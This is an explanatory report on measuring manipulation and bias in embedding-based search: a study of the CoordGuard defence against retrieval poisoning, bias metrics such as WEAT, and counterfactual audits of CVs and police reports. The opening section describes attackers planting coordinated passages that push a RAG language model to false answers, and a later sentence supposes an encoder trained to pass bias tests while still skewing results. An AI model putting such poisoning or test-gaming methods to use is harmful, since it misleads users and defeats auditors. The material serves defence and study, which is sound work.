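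For each of 1,000 questions in the main experiment, the attacker planted three passages supporting the same false answer, and the retriever returned five passages. At least one planted passage was among the five in 94.1% of tests, and all three were in 52.9%. The table shows how often the language model gave the false answer when at least one planted passage was retrieved, and its accuracy without an attack. CoordGuard can use a different encoder from the retriever's, and the researchers tried e5 and Contriever.

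| Set-up | False answer given | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 57.6% | 32.8% |
| CoordGuard, always removes (e5) | 16.7% | 19.2% |
| CoordGuard, always removes (Contriever) | 21.1% | 25.4% |
| CoordGuard, gated (Contriever) | 33.1% | 31.5% |

Two earlier defences that rely on agreement between passages reduced the rate of false answers only to 51.2%, because the planted passages were often the largest group in agreement.

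CoordGuard with e5, the version with the fewest false answers, loses most of the benefit of retrieval. The language model answered 15.5% of the questions correctly without any documents. Ordinary RAG raised that by 17.3 percentage points, and CoordGuard removed 13.6 of those points. The loss depends on the questions, and was only 1.6 points on another dataset, HotpotQA. The gated version loses less accuracy but lets about twice as many attacks succeed.

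CoordGuard would probably flag some true but one-sided passages, because it ignores whether a claim is true. Li and colleagues tested only false claims. But in one test, the planted passages gave different false answers to the same question, and a group still formed 94% of the time. Ten variations on one opinion, like those of Wu and Saxena, should form a group at least as easily.

CoordGuard would be less useful if the attacker filled all of the top five results, as Wu and Saxena's passages nearly did. When Li and colleagues planted five passages per question instead of three, it reduced the rate of false answers only from 55.7% to 38.3%. A single planted passage is also harder to catch, because there is no other planted passage to match it with.

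CoordGuard also flags legitimate passages that agree with each other. The e5 version that always removes a group did so for 90% of clean queries, and typically deleted about half of the passages. In 80% of the cases where the system lost a correct answer as a result, the deleted group contained the only passages supporting that answer. The group scores separate attacked from clean searches only moderately well. Across seven encoders, a randomly chosen attacked search had a 66% to 74% chance of scoring higher than a clean one, compared with 50% for guessing.

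A filter like this could introduce its own skew on a contested topic. If four of five retrieved pages report that a vaccine is safe and the fifth disputes it, the four are likely to form the tightest group. If the filter removed them, the language model would be left with only the dissenting page.

Li and colleagues recommend combining the geometry of the embeddings with records of where documents came from. If newspapers that have covered a subject for years publish similar pages, they probably honestly agree. Similar pages are more suspicious when several new accounts uploaded them in the same week.

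## How are associations in the space measured?

Auditors use association tests to check whether the encoder itself is skewed, because records of where documents came from can't show this. These tests compare how close two sets of words or sentences are to chosen attributes. The best known is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017 in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair concepts such as "insect" and "unpleasant".

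### The Word Embedding Association Test

A WEAT needs four lists of words. The target sets X and Y contain the things to compare, such as flowers and insects. The attribute sets A and B contain opposing qualities, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The test has four steps:

1. For each target word w, take its average cosine similarity to the words in A and subtract its average similarity to the words in B. The result is the word's association, s(w, A, B), which is positive if w lies nearer to A.
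2. Add up the associations in X and subtract the total for Y. This gives the differential association, S.
3. Divide the difference between the two sets' average associations by the standard deviation of all the associations. This gives the effect size, d.
4. Pool the target words, split them into two equal sets in every possible way, and repeat step 2 for each split. The one-sided p-value is the share of splits with a result at least as large as the original.

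In symbols, the first three steps are

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

S = Σ s(x, A, B) − Σ s(y, A, B)

d = [ mean s(x, A, B) − mean s(y, A, B) ] / SD s(w, A, B)

where a, b, x and y run over the words in A, B, X and Y, and the standard deviation covers X and Y together. The fourth step is a permutation test. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) explains why it is needed: a large effect size may be an artefact of how the vectors are distributed, and random splits of the same words show how often that happens.

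Suppose the two words in X have associations of 0.10 and 0.06, and the two in Y have −0.02 and −0.06. The averages, 0.08 and −0.04, differ by 0.12. The sample standard deviation of the four associations is 0.073, so the effect size is 0.12/0.073, or 1.64. That is close to the maximum, which is 1.73 for four words and approaches 2 for longer lists. But four words can be split into two equal groups in only six ways. The original split gives the largest difference of the six, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17.

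Short word lists can't give strong evidence, however well they separate. The lowest possible p-value is 1/20 with three words per set, 1/70 with four and 1/12,870 with eight. The published formula counts only the splits that score higher than the original, which would make the p-value in the example zero. An auditor should also count the original split.

An earlier draft of the study, by Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), titled *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, gives results for GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text:

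| Target sets | Attribute sets | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments and weapons | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.53 |
| European American and African American names | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.41 |
| Male and female names | Career and family | 1.81 |
| Maths and arts words | Male and female | 1.06 |
| Science and arts words | Male and female | 1.24 |

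The p-values range from about 0.01 to below one in ten million. The "subjects" are words, not people, so these values mean something different than they do in psychology. A low value means that a random division of the target words would rarely produce a gap this large. It doesn't show that the gap would appear with different words or in another training run.

### A large effect size can come from a small skew

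An auditor needs to report the difference in average associations alongside the effect size, because the effect size doesn't show how large that difference is. If every association in the worked example were a tenth as large, the averages would differ by 0.012 instead of 0.12. The standard deviation would also shrink to a tenth, so the effect size would still be 1.64. A difference of 0.12 in cosine similarity could reorder many search results, while a difference of 0.012 would reorder only documents that were nearly tied.

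*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) notes that WEAT began as an indicator that a bias exists, and that researchers only later used it to predict bias. A score used to rank encoders must meet stricter requirements than one used only to detect bias. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) set two in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*. The score should have the same possible range in every model, and it should equal zero only if every target is equally close to both groups. They prove that each part of WEAT meets one requirement and fails the other.

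The association of a single word meets the second requirement but not the first. If â and b̂ are the averages of the attribute vectors, each scaled to length 1, the association is

s(w, A, B) = cos(w, â − b̂) · ‖â − b̂‖

The largest possible association is ‖â − b̂‖, the distance between the averages of the two attribute sets. If each set has one word and the two words have a cosine similarity of 0, an association can reach 1.41. If their similarity is 0.9, it can't exceed 0.45, so a score of 0.2 is much more extreme in the second case.

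The effect size has a fixed range but can be zero even when individual words are skewed. Suppose X and Y each contain one word with an association of 0.10 and one with −0.10. Both sets average zero, so the effect size is zero, although all four words are skewed. If all the words are skewed in the same direction by the same amount, the standard deviation is zero and the effect size is undefined.

The effect size also depends on the spread within each set. If both words in X had associations of 0.08 and both in Y had −0.04, the averages would still differ by 0.12, but the effect size would rise from 1.64 to its maximum of 1.73. As Schröder and colleagues point out, WEAT can confirm that a particular stereotype exists in a model but can't prove that it is absent.

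*Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2022) proposes a replacement called SAME. It averages the absolute sizes of the words' biases, so opposite leanings can't cancel out, and the paper proves that it meets both requirements. The researchers tested the scores against known biases by retraining BERT, an early Google language model, on deliberately biased text.

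Averaging absolute values discards the direction of each word's bias, so the 2021 version of *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* adds two measures. The mean of the individual biases shows whether the whole set leans one way, and their standard deviation shows whether different words lean different ways. For example, if all occupations leaned male, but engineering more than nursing, subtracting one target set's bias from another's would detect the difference between the occupations but miss the male bias they share.

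### Projection onto a group direction

Projection doesn't need a second target set, so it can measure a lean shared by all the words. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* finds a gender direction by taking ten pairs such as "she" and "he", subtracting one vector from the other in each pair, and computing the direction g along which these differences vary most. A word's projection on g shows which gender it leans toward and by how much. The study summarises a set N of words that ought to be neutral as

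DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

A lower c makes the measure stricter about small associations. With c set to 1, the score for 327 occupations in word2vec was 0.08. Unlike WEAT's effect size, this score falls to a tenth of its value if every projection shrinks to a tenth.

The study also estimates how much of the similarity between two supposedly neutral words comes from gender. It removes both words' components along g, rescales the vectors and measures the similarity again. If the similarity falls from 0.30 to 0.10, the gender share is 0.20/0.30, or 67%, which is the share the study found for "receptionist" and "softball". An auditor could use the same calculation to estimate how much of a firm's similarity to "bankruptcy" comes from a general direction of praise and blame.

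WEAT's association is also a projection, as the formula with â and b̂ shows, but onto the difference between two averages. The two directions can differ. Schröder and colleagues construct a case in which word pairs differ by a small, consistent amount horizontally and by a large amount vertically, up in one pair and down in the other. The direction of greatest variation, which DirectBias uses, is vertical, even though the groups' averages differ only horizontally. As a result, DirectBias gives its maximum score to a word equally close to both groups and zero to a word clearly closer to one. Plotting the pair differences before combining them would reveal the problem.

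### Can bias survive a low score?

The study that introduced the gender direction also proposed removing it from neutral words. After this "hard debiasing", the neutral words' projections onto the gender direction are zero by construction. Gonen and Goldberg tested whether gender information remained in the embeddings in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019). They also tested GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe trained to confine most gender information to one coordinate, which users can then drop.

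The researchers took the words that had leaned most strongly male or female before debiasing. They used an algorithm to sort 1,000 of these words into two clusters without labels for their original leaning. They then trained a classifier on 1,000 words and used it to predict the original leaning of 4,000 others. They also measured how strongly a word's original leaning correlated with the number of male-leaning words among its nearest neighbours.

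| Test | Original word2vec | Hard-debiased | Original GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters matching the original leaning | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correct guesses by the classifier | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation between leaning and neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

Debiasing moved "nurse" away from explicitly female words but left it near "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure bias but doesn't determine it, so removing that direction mostly hides the bias.

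Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, reply that debiasing covers only the word pairs used to define gender, so removing the difference between "man" and "woman" does not necessarily remove the difference between "policeman" and "policewoman". Schröder and colleagues suggest that the clusters may partly reflect something other than gender, such as types of occupation that happen to match stereotypes.

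That could explain some of the clustering, but it doesn't easily explain another of Gonen and Goldberg's results. They ran three WEATs on the debiased vectors, using male and female first names. The associations with family and career, arts and maths, and arts and science all remained significant, although the last only narrowly in the hard-debiased vectors (p = 0.047). First names are plainly gendered, so some gender association survived outside the word pairs that defined the gender direction.

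An attacker could exploit this gap by training an encoder to score zero on a published test while leaving a firm's embedding close to hostile terms. None of these studies tried this attack. It would be harder to carry out if auditors also checked the target's nearest neighbours and tested with words that no public benchmark uses.

### Zero may not mean neutral

Projection onto the difference between two groups seems to give a natural midpoint at zero. *Whose Centre Holds?* (June 2026) tests whether zero is neutral on a race dimension with African names at one end and European names at the other. The study projected 180 everyday words, such as names of tools and places, onto this dimension in three sets of word vectors.

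In vectors trained mainly on Wikipedia and news, at least 99% of the words scored closer to European names, with average scores between −0.24 and −0.31 depending on the set of names. Vectors trained on South African news leaned the same way, but by only 0.03 to 0.04 for most name sets, and the lean in Google News vectors was very small. An auditor who took zero as the baseline in the first model would conclude that almost any word was biased toward European names.

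The study also compared scores on the two-ended scale with the words' similarity to each end alone. One end usually had more influence. This was the African end in Google News and the European end in the South African vectors. The more influential end was usually the one with the wider spread of neutral words around it, so using equal numbers of names at each end did not balance the scale.

*Whose Centre Holds?* interprets the lean as evidence that whiteness is an unmarked norm in the vectors. The geometry can't rule out another explanation, that European names appear in a wider range of English texts. Word frequency explained less than 17% of the variation in scores, but when the researchers used rare words, the lean nearly vanished in the South African vectors and reversed slightly for most name sets in Google News. The five raters who judged whether the words were neutral also agreed very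 little, although the researchers kept only words with a low average rating for racial association.

Whatever the cause, an auditor can measure neutral words first and score the target relative to them, and can report the target's similarity to each end separately. WEAT is less exposed to this problem because it subtracts one target set's scores from another's, which removes any lean both sets share.

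### How much depends on the word lists?

Ethayarajh and colleagues show that someone can get a desired result from WEAT by choosing the attribute words. WEAT rates "door" as more male than "curtain" when the attributes are "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they are "man" and "woman". The effect size has its maximum magnitude of 2 in both cases. With one word in each target set, the standard deviation is always half the difference between the two words' association scores, so even a negligible difference gives 2 or −2.

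They describe these results as highly significant, with a p-value of zero. But two words can be split in only two ways, and the p-value is zero because the test leaves out the original split. Including it gives a p-value of 0.5. The example is therefore a good argument against tiny lists, but weaker evidence against WEAT with 25 words per set. Results from longer lists still depend somewhat on the choice of words. In the draft by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, one set of names had an effect size of 1.50 with the original pleasant and unpleasant words and 1.28 with a shorter, more recent list.

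Differences in word frequency can also distort scores based on longer word lists. In GloVe and the skip-gram version of word2vec, common words tend to have longer vectors, and the dot product reflects how words occur together. Suppose a neutral word has a vector of length 2 and a dot product of 2 with both "honest" and "crooked". If those vectors have lengths of 5 and 4, the cosine similarities are 0.20 and 0.25. The word seems to lean toward "crooked" only because "honest" is more common. This distortion is small for pairs such as "man" and "woman", which have similar frequencies, but lists of praise and blame may be less evenly matched. WEAT is also sensitive to rare words, so removing a few articles from the training corpus could reverse a score in experiments by Brunet and colleagues.

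Ethayarajh and colleagues propose the relational inner product association (RIPA), which is the dot product of a word vector and a group direction, without dividing by the word vector's length. They used it to compare the skew in skip-gram vectors with the skew in the training text. On average, training did not make most words more gendered than they were in the text, but it did amplify the gender association of stereotyped words.

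Schröder and colleagues respond that cosine similarity is the right measure when an application compares texts with it. This is a strong reply for search systems, where a skew in the cosine affects rankings whatever its cause. The frequency argument also relies on a theory of GloVe and skip-gram, and vector length has no effect in encoders that scale every embedding to length 1. Frequency may still affect the directions of their embeddings, so it is still sensible to match the lists for frequency.

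Several methods try to make the choice of words less arbitrary:

- *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) takes its attributes from large published lexicons of emotional and gendered words. It finds no clear difference in how positive or negative male and female names are.
- *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) generates tests automatically, so that an auditor doesn't have to guess what to look for. Its example is an American expert who might not think of testing Indian surnames for caste bias.
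- *Anchoring race*, from 2026, uses statistical checks and human ratings to choose words for race dimensions. Names from sub-Saharan Africa and Europe gave more stable dimensions than American names.

SD-WEAT removes the need to divide the attributes into two sets. Gray, Milanova and Wu (2024), in *Enhancing Bias Assessment for Complex Term Groups in Language Embedding Models*, designed it for categories such as age, where "middle-aged" belongs to neither end. They pool all the attribute words, draw two random sets of two words each, and compute WEAT's effect size. They repeat this 100 times, and the score is the standard deviation of the 100 effect sizes:

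SD-WEAT = SD(d₁, d₂, …, d₁₀₀)

If the targets differ in how close they are to particular attribute words, the effect size varies widely as those words move between sets. Random words also cause variation, so the researchers compare the score with a control that draws attributes from GloVe's whole vocabulary.

Across the ten original WEATs, SD-WEAT scores in GloVe correlated with WEAT scores at 0.786. SD-WEAT scores also depended less on the choice of words. Two tests with the same sets of names but different pleasant and unpleasant words scored 1.50 and 1.28 on WEAT, and 0.96 and 0.98 on SD-WEAT. Gray and colleagues also found that SD-WEAT varied less between training runs, though its narrower range of scores may partly explain this.

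Because a standard deviation has no sign, SD-WEAT can indicate that two groups differ in their closeness to praise and blame, but not which group is closer to praise and which to blame. It can also miss effects that WEAT finds. The science and arts test had a p-value of 0.005 with WEAT but 0.28 with SD-WEAT, because random words often produced variation just as large. SD-WEAT is better suited to a first search for skew than to confirming an accusation about a particular group or firm.

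### From words to sentences

Caliskan and colleagues designed WEAT for models with one fixed vector per word. In 2019, May and colleagues introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which puts each word into simple sentences such as "This is a [word]" and applies the WEAT formulas to the sentence embeddings, so it can be used on modern encoders. According to Schröder and colleagues, May and colleagues got rather inconsistent results and stressed that the test can detect bias but not rule it out.

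Short templates have two weaknesses. First, the shared words "This is a" may account for much of each embedding, which makes differences between groups harder to detect. Second, few people type such sentences into a search engine, so the scores may not reflect the inputs that matter. In 2019, Tan and Celis used the vector of the word of interest instead of the vector of the whole sentence. This avoids the first weakness but doesn't test the vector that a search engine would use.

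The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), which Guo and Caliskan introduced in 2021, replaces templates with many naturally occurring sentences that contain each word. It computes an effect size for each sample of sentences, then combines the results with a statistical model that allows the true effect to vary between contexts, giving a spread as well as an average. An encoder might show no skew when a nationality appears in sports reports and a strong one when it appears in crime reports, and a single template would miss this difference. However, real sentences about two groups often cover different subjects, so CEAT's results reflect differences in the sampled text as well as the encoder's skew. Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem but lose some realism.

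An embedding can fail to fully reflect a fact stated in the sentence. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a Dutch BERT model from scratch and learned a gender direction from thousands of gendered words in real sentences. They projected job titles onto this direction from sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). The job's vector often stayed on the male side despite the pronoun, and the model did much better when the pronoun matched the stereotype. They measured the vectors of individual words, so a sentence encoder might behave differently.

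The Python package *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) makes WEAT easy to run, but the user has to specify how to extract an embedding from the model. Its example for BERT takes the first token's vector. If a search system's encoder averages all its token vectors instead, the same code would test a vector that the system never uses.

### Why raw cosines mislead in modern encoders

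Anisotropy, the bunching of vectors that makes some spaces easier to crowd, also distorts raw cosines. A single large coordinate can cause it. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they share only the first coordinate. If most texts have a similar value there, that coordinate carries little information about what any of them means.

A simple model shows the effect on association tests. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and consists of a common part m, which is the same for all texts, and an individual part r at right angles to it:

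e = √ρ · m + √(1 − ρ) · r

Both m and r have length 1, and ρ is between 0 and 1. The cosine similarity of two texts is then

cos(e₁, e₂) = ρ + (1 − ρ) · cos(r₁, r₂)

If ρ is 0.6, two texts whose individual parts are at right angles have a raw cosine of 0.6. If two pairs of texts differ by 0.10 in the similarity of their individual parts, their raw cosines differ by only 0.04.

A WEAT association is the difference between two average cosines, so the constant ρ cancels, but the difference still shrinks by the factor 1 − ρ. The effect size doesn't change because its numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor. This makes it useful for comparing patterns between encoders, but it also means the effect size doesn't measure how far apart the targets are in the cosines that a search engine uses. Scores that average raw similarities to a group, without subtracting a contrasting group, are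 affected more because the constant stays in.

In real encoders, the size of the common part varies between texts. Suppose the component along m is 0.8 for praise and 0.7 for blame. A target with a component of 0.75 gains 0.75 × (0.8 − 0.7), or 0.075, in its association with praise, whatever its topic. Comparing two target sets cancels this gain if their components along m are equal. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the gains are 0.08 and 0.06, which leaves a difference of 0.02 that doesn't come from the individual parts.

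A common correction is to embed a large sample of ordinary texts, subtract their average vector from every embedding and scale the results back to length 1. In the simple model, this removes the common part exactly. With real data, the result depends on the sample, which should resemble the system's own queries and documents. The correction can also leave other dominant directions in place. If the search system ranks by raw cosines, an auditor should also report the uncorrected scores, because they affect the results users see.

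### Testing a company, a party or a topic

WEAT's formulas work for any targets, including flowers and insects. A company is harder to test than a social group because it has one main name instead of dozens. An auditor could put the name into 20 neutral sentences, but treating these as 20 separate targets would exaggerate the evidence, since all 20 share one name.

An auditor can compare a firm with its peers by putting the names of the firm and 40 competitors into the same sentences, such as "We received a quote from [name]", and averaging each firm's associations with praise and blame across the sentences into a score. If the firm under test has the lowest score of the 41, the one-sided p-value is 1/41, or about 0.024, provided that nothing else sets it apart from the others. The peers should therefore match it in industry, size and press coverage. For example, a bank would probably be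 closer to "fraud" than a bakery, because banks write a lot about preventing fraud.

The attributes should express a judgement that could apply to any of the targets. "Honours its contracts" and "breaks its contracts" would suit most firms. In *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings after SCM-based intersectional bias mitigation*, Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) build more general directions for warmth and competence. Each uses 15 pairs of opposites, such as "sociable" and "unsociable" for warmth or "able" and "unable" for competence. The directions don't depend on a particular social group, so an auditor could try them on companies or parties, although the researchers tested only gender and race in static word vectors. They also warn that cultures differ in how they judge social behaviour.

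Political parties fit the original WEAT more easily, because each has many politicians whose names can form a target set. The sets can be matched for office and prominence, and the attributes can be words such as "honest" and "corrupt". Policy words make poor attributes because a green party's closeness to "climate", for example, is expected and doesn't show favour or hostility. Governing parties get more criticism in the news than small opposition parties, so an auditor could add a comparison with parties that held power at other times.

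A topic such as nuclear power may have no proper names, so the targets could be several phrasings of the topic, with coal, wind and solar power as comparisons and statements about safety and danger as attributes. If the concern is which side of a debate a text supports, an auditor could instead use Wu and Saxena's polarization score.

Sometimes real differences should count in the baseline. The 2016 draft by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues includes a companion to WEAT called the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT), which gives each target its own score:

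s(w, A, B) = [ mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b) ] / SD cos(w, x)

Here x runs over all the attribute words. The researchers compared the scores of 50 occupations with the share of women in each and found a correlation of 0.90. An auditor could similarly compare firms' scores with their regulatory penalties. A firm much closer to "misconduct" than its penalties predict would be worth investigating, although penalties are an incomplete record of behaviour.

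When a reference model is available, the auditor can run the same test on both models. Suppose the firm's association with praise is 0.01 in the parent model and −0.05 in the model under test, while its peers' associations fall by 0.01 on average. The firm's association has fallen by 0.06, of which 0.05 is specific to the firm. Comparing effect sizes could hide this change, because each model's effect size uses that model's own standard deviation. Raw associations have the problem that Schröder and colleagues identified, because their range depends on the distance between the attribute sets, which further training may have changed. Dividing each association by ‖â − b̂‖ gives cos(w, â − b̂), which has the same range in both models.

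## How is skew in search results measured?

An association score describes positions in the embedding space, not the ranked list that users see. To measure skew in the list, an auditor can use counterfactual pairs, which are texts that differ only in the group or topic they name. Economists study hiring the same way, by answering job adverts with fictitious CVs that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name and comparing how many replies each version gets.

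### From a pair of texts to a change in rank

The method has five steps:

1. Take a text, such as a CV or a police report, and make a version for each group by changing only the words that name it.
2. Choose queries that don't mention the groups.
3. Compute each version's cosine similarity to each query.
4. Rank each version separately among the same set of other documents.
5. Compare the versions' similarities, ranks and presence in the top results.

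For the fourth step, Jouanneau and colleagues define a version's rank as one plus the number of competing documents more similar to the query. The two versions never compete with each other, so the comparison shows how different wording in the profile would change one freelancer's rank.

The mean paired difference is the average gap in similarity between versions A and B of a text t, taken over n combinations of a text and a query q:

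D = (1/n) Σ [ s(q, t_A) − s(q, t_B) ]

The rank change is B's rank minus A's, which is positive when A gets the better place. Exposure weights each position by the attention it is likely to receive. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, credit the idea to Singh and Joachims (2018) and describe exposure as a decreasing function of rank. A common choice is

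exposure = 1 / log₂(rank + 1)

which gives 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth.

Suppose version A has a similarity of 0.81 to each of two queries and version B has 0.785. The other documents' similarity scores are close together for one query and spread out for the other.

| | Crowded query | Sparse query |
|---|---|---|
| Similarities of the other documents | 0.82, 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 | 0.90, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 |
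| Paired difference | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Rank of A and of B | 2 and 4 | 2 and 2 |
| Exposure of A and of B | 0.63 and 0.43 | 0.63 and 0.63 |

The paired difference is the same for both queries, but B loses about a third of its exposure on the crowded query and none on the sparse one. If the system shows only three results, B also drops out of the results for the crowded query.

Averages of signed differences can hide large changes that cancel out, so Jouanneau and colleagues report three measures together. Top-ten overlap takes the cases in which at least one version reaches the top ten and gives the share in which both do. The average rank shift ignores direction. The direction score orders the shifts by size, adds up the order numbers on each side and compares the totals. It is −1 if every shift favours the masculine version and +1 if every shift favours the feminine one. These are some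 of their results for French profiles and long project descriptions:

| Model | Top-ten overlap | Average rank shift | Direction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (base) | 0.20 | 525 | −0.99 |
| BGE-m3 | 0.59 | 152 | −0.36 |
| Arctic Embed (medium) | 0.62 | 162 | −0.03 |
| Arctic Embed (v2, large) | 0.74 | 114 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 0.83 | 106 | −0.22 |

The direction score alone would mislead an auditor in the following two cases, because it doesn't measure how far profiles move. The medium Arctic model moves profiles a long way but favours neither gender overall. In English, Qwen3 has a direction score of 0.98, but its average shift is under half a position.

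### Police reports that differ in one word

Dutta (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Embedding Models*, applied the method to searches that police might run. A language model wrote 50 short incident reports: 20 about violent crime, 20 about property crime and 10 neutral ones, such as a witness coming forward. Four versions of each report described the person as White, Black, Asian or Hispanic, and a fifth gave no race. The reports never mentioned the victim's race or anyone's gender.

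The 20 queries included "Who assaulted someone?" and "Who broke into a house?", and none mentioned race. Dutta used six embedding models to compare each query with the reports of the matching type, which gave 1,800 similarities per model.

Adding "White" made no significant difference to a report's similarity. "Asian" and "Hispanic" lowered it for all three types of report, and "Black" lowered it for both types of crime report. The drop for "Black" in neutral reports had a p-value of 0.016, above the study's threshold of 0.0125, which was adjusted for multiple tests. Since "White" also adds a word, the extra length alone can't explain the drop for the other descriptors.

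Reports that named a Black suspect moved slightly further from the crime queries, so the pattern doesn't suggest that the models place Black people nearer to crime. Dutta suggests that the models treat "White" as the default and other descriptors as details that make a report less relevant. The gap between the highest and lowest average similarity was 0.0126 for property crime, 0.0085 for neutral reports and 0.0062 for violent crime, so the effect is not specific to violence or even to crime.

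It's also unclear who the skew harms. Appearing in search results helps a job applicant but may not help a suspect. If a search misses reports that name Hispanic suspects, White suspects get more scrutiny, and victims of the missed incidents may get less help.

Dutta's largest effect size is 0.068 standard deviations, and anything under 0.2 is conventionally called negligible. But that standard deviation evidently includes the large differences between incidents and between models. For "Hispanic" in violent crime reports, the shift is small by this measure (0.032) but fairly consistent, since the test statistic of 11.36 over 960 pairs implies an average shift of about 0.37 standard deviations of the paired differences.

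The p-values overstate the certainty, because the 960 pairs come from only 20 reports and eight queries, run through six models. An early version of the audit in Yadav (2026), *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, had the same problem on a larger scale. It compared every man's biography with every woman's in the same profession, producing up to 290 million pairs from a few thousand people. With that many pairs, a difference of 0.0046 in average similarity had a p-value of about zero. Yadav replaced the test with one that treats each of 28 professions as a single observation. Dutta's published tests also pool the six models, so they don't show that every model is significantly biased, as Dutta's paper states.

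The results by model cover violent and property crime. The similarity range is the gap between the highest and lowest average similarity across the five versions. Rank displacement is the average distance in rank, in either direction, from the version that doesn't mention race.

| Model | Similarity range | Rank displacement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.0063 | 1.82 |
| multi-qa-mpnet-base-cos-v1 | 0.0180 | 3.49 |
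| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.0193 | 6.24 |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 0.0064 | 6.49 |
| multi-qa-MiniLM-L6-cos-v1 | 0.0194 | 7.18 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 0.0043 | 7.44 |

Ada-002 has the smallest similarity range but the largest rank displacement, probably because its embeddings are bunched so tightly that a tiny change in similarity moves a report past several others. Raw similarities can mislead even when comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version. Yadav found that one kind of fine-tuning cut the average similarity between men's and women's biographies from 0.776 to 0.599, which looks like a large increase in bias. Once corrected for the overall shape of the space, the difference was unstable and sometimes changed sign.

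Dutta recommends choosing a less biased model as the first remedy and rates text-embedding-3-small best overall. Switching to it from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 cuts the similarity range by 67% and reduces rank displacement from 6.24 to 1.82. Dutta also suggests ada-002 for agencies that care most about low bias, but this is poor advice because that model moves reports far in the ranking. Cost should not decide the choice, because at the paper's own figures of $0.02 per million tokens and 365,000 tokens a month, the searches would cost less than one cent, not the stated $7.30. The study did not measure how well each model finds the right reports, so an agency would have to test that itself.

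In *Auditing and Mitigating Demographic Bias in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems* (2026), Dutta ranked all five versions of every report in one list, so a report that falls behind just one other incident can drop five places. A displacement of 7.44 may mean that a report fell behind one or two incidents. In a real archive with thousands of similar reports, the same change in similarity could move a report down far more places. Dutta reports a highest average displacement of 9.58 places for a single racial descriptor and plans to repeat the experiment on real police records.

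### Names on CVs

An earlier audit, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), used names instead of explicit descriptions. Wilson and Caliskan took 554 real CVs and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They put a first name typical of Black men, Black women, White men or White women at the top of each CV, always followed by the surname Williams. They then used three embedding models built on the language model Mistral-7B to compare the CVs with the job descriptions.

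For each job, the researchers selected the 10% of CVs with the highest similarity and tested whether each group made up an equal share. Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each comparison. White names were significantly favoured in 85.1% of the tests for race and Black names in 8.6%. No whole number of tests out of 27 gives 8.6%, so these figures may pool several cut-offs. Male names were favoured in 51.9% of the tests for gender and female names in 11.1%.

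Black men's names fared worst, losing to White men's names in all 27 tests and to Black women's names in 66.7%. Between White men's and White women's names, there was no significant difference in more than half the tests. An audit that tested race and gender only separately would not have shown how much worse Black men's names did than Black women's.

These percentages measure how often a difference was significant, not how large it was. Each group had only 20 names, or 40 when the researchers combined two groups, so a few unusual names could influence thousands of comparisons.

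The result depended on how common the names were. In the main experiment, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in a large text corpus as the Black male names, roughly matching the ratio of the two groups in the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names, the result reversed.

| White names compared with Black names | Tests favouring White names | Tests favouring Black names |
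|---|---|---|
| More common, as in the population | 85.1% | 8.6% |
| Equally common | 22.2% | 51.9% |

The first row is closer to what real applicants would experience, because their names have realistic frequencies. The second row suggests that much of the disadvantage comes from having a rare name and not from the name's racial association itself. A company trying to fix the problem would need both results.

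Shortening the CVs to a name and job title raised the share of tests with significant gender differences from 63% to 85.2%. All of the increase favoured women. A name makes up a larger part of a short text, so it probably has more influence on the embedding.

Later studies don't show one consistent direction. Jouanneau and colleagues found near-zero shifts in English, but this is weak evidence about names because their English profiles differ only in a few pronouns. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 13 language models that judge CVs by generating an answer instead of comparing embeddings. Only GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, favoured White and male candidates. That model answered yes 1.92 percentage points more often for men than for women, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points.

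*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), also on generative models, compared CVs with names to versions without them. Some models gave the named CVs lower scores whichever group the name suggested, and others gave them higher scores. Comparing two groups only with each other would hide an effect that applies to both.

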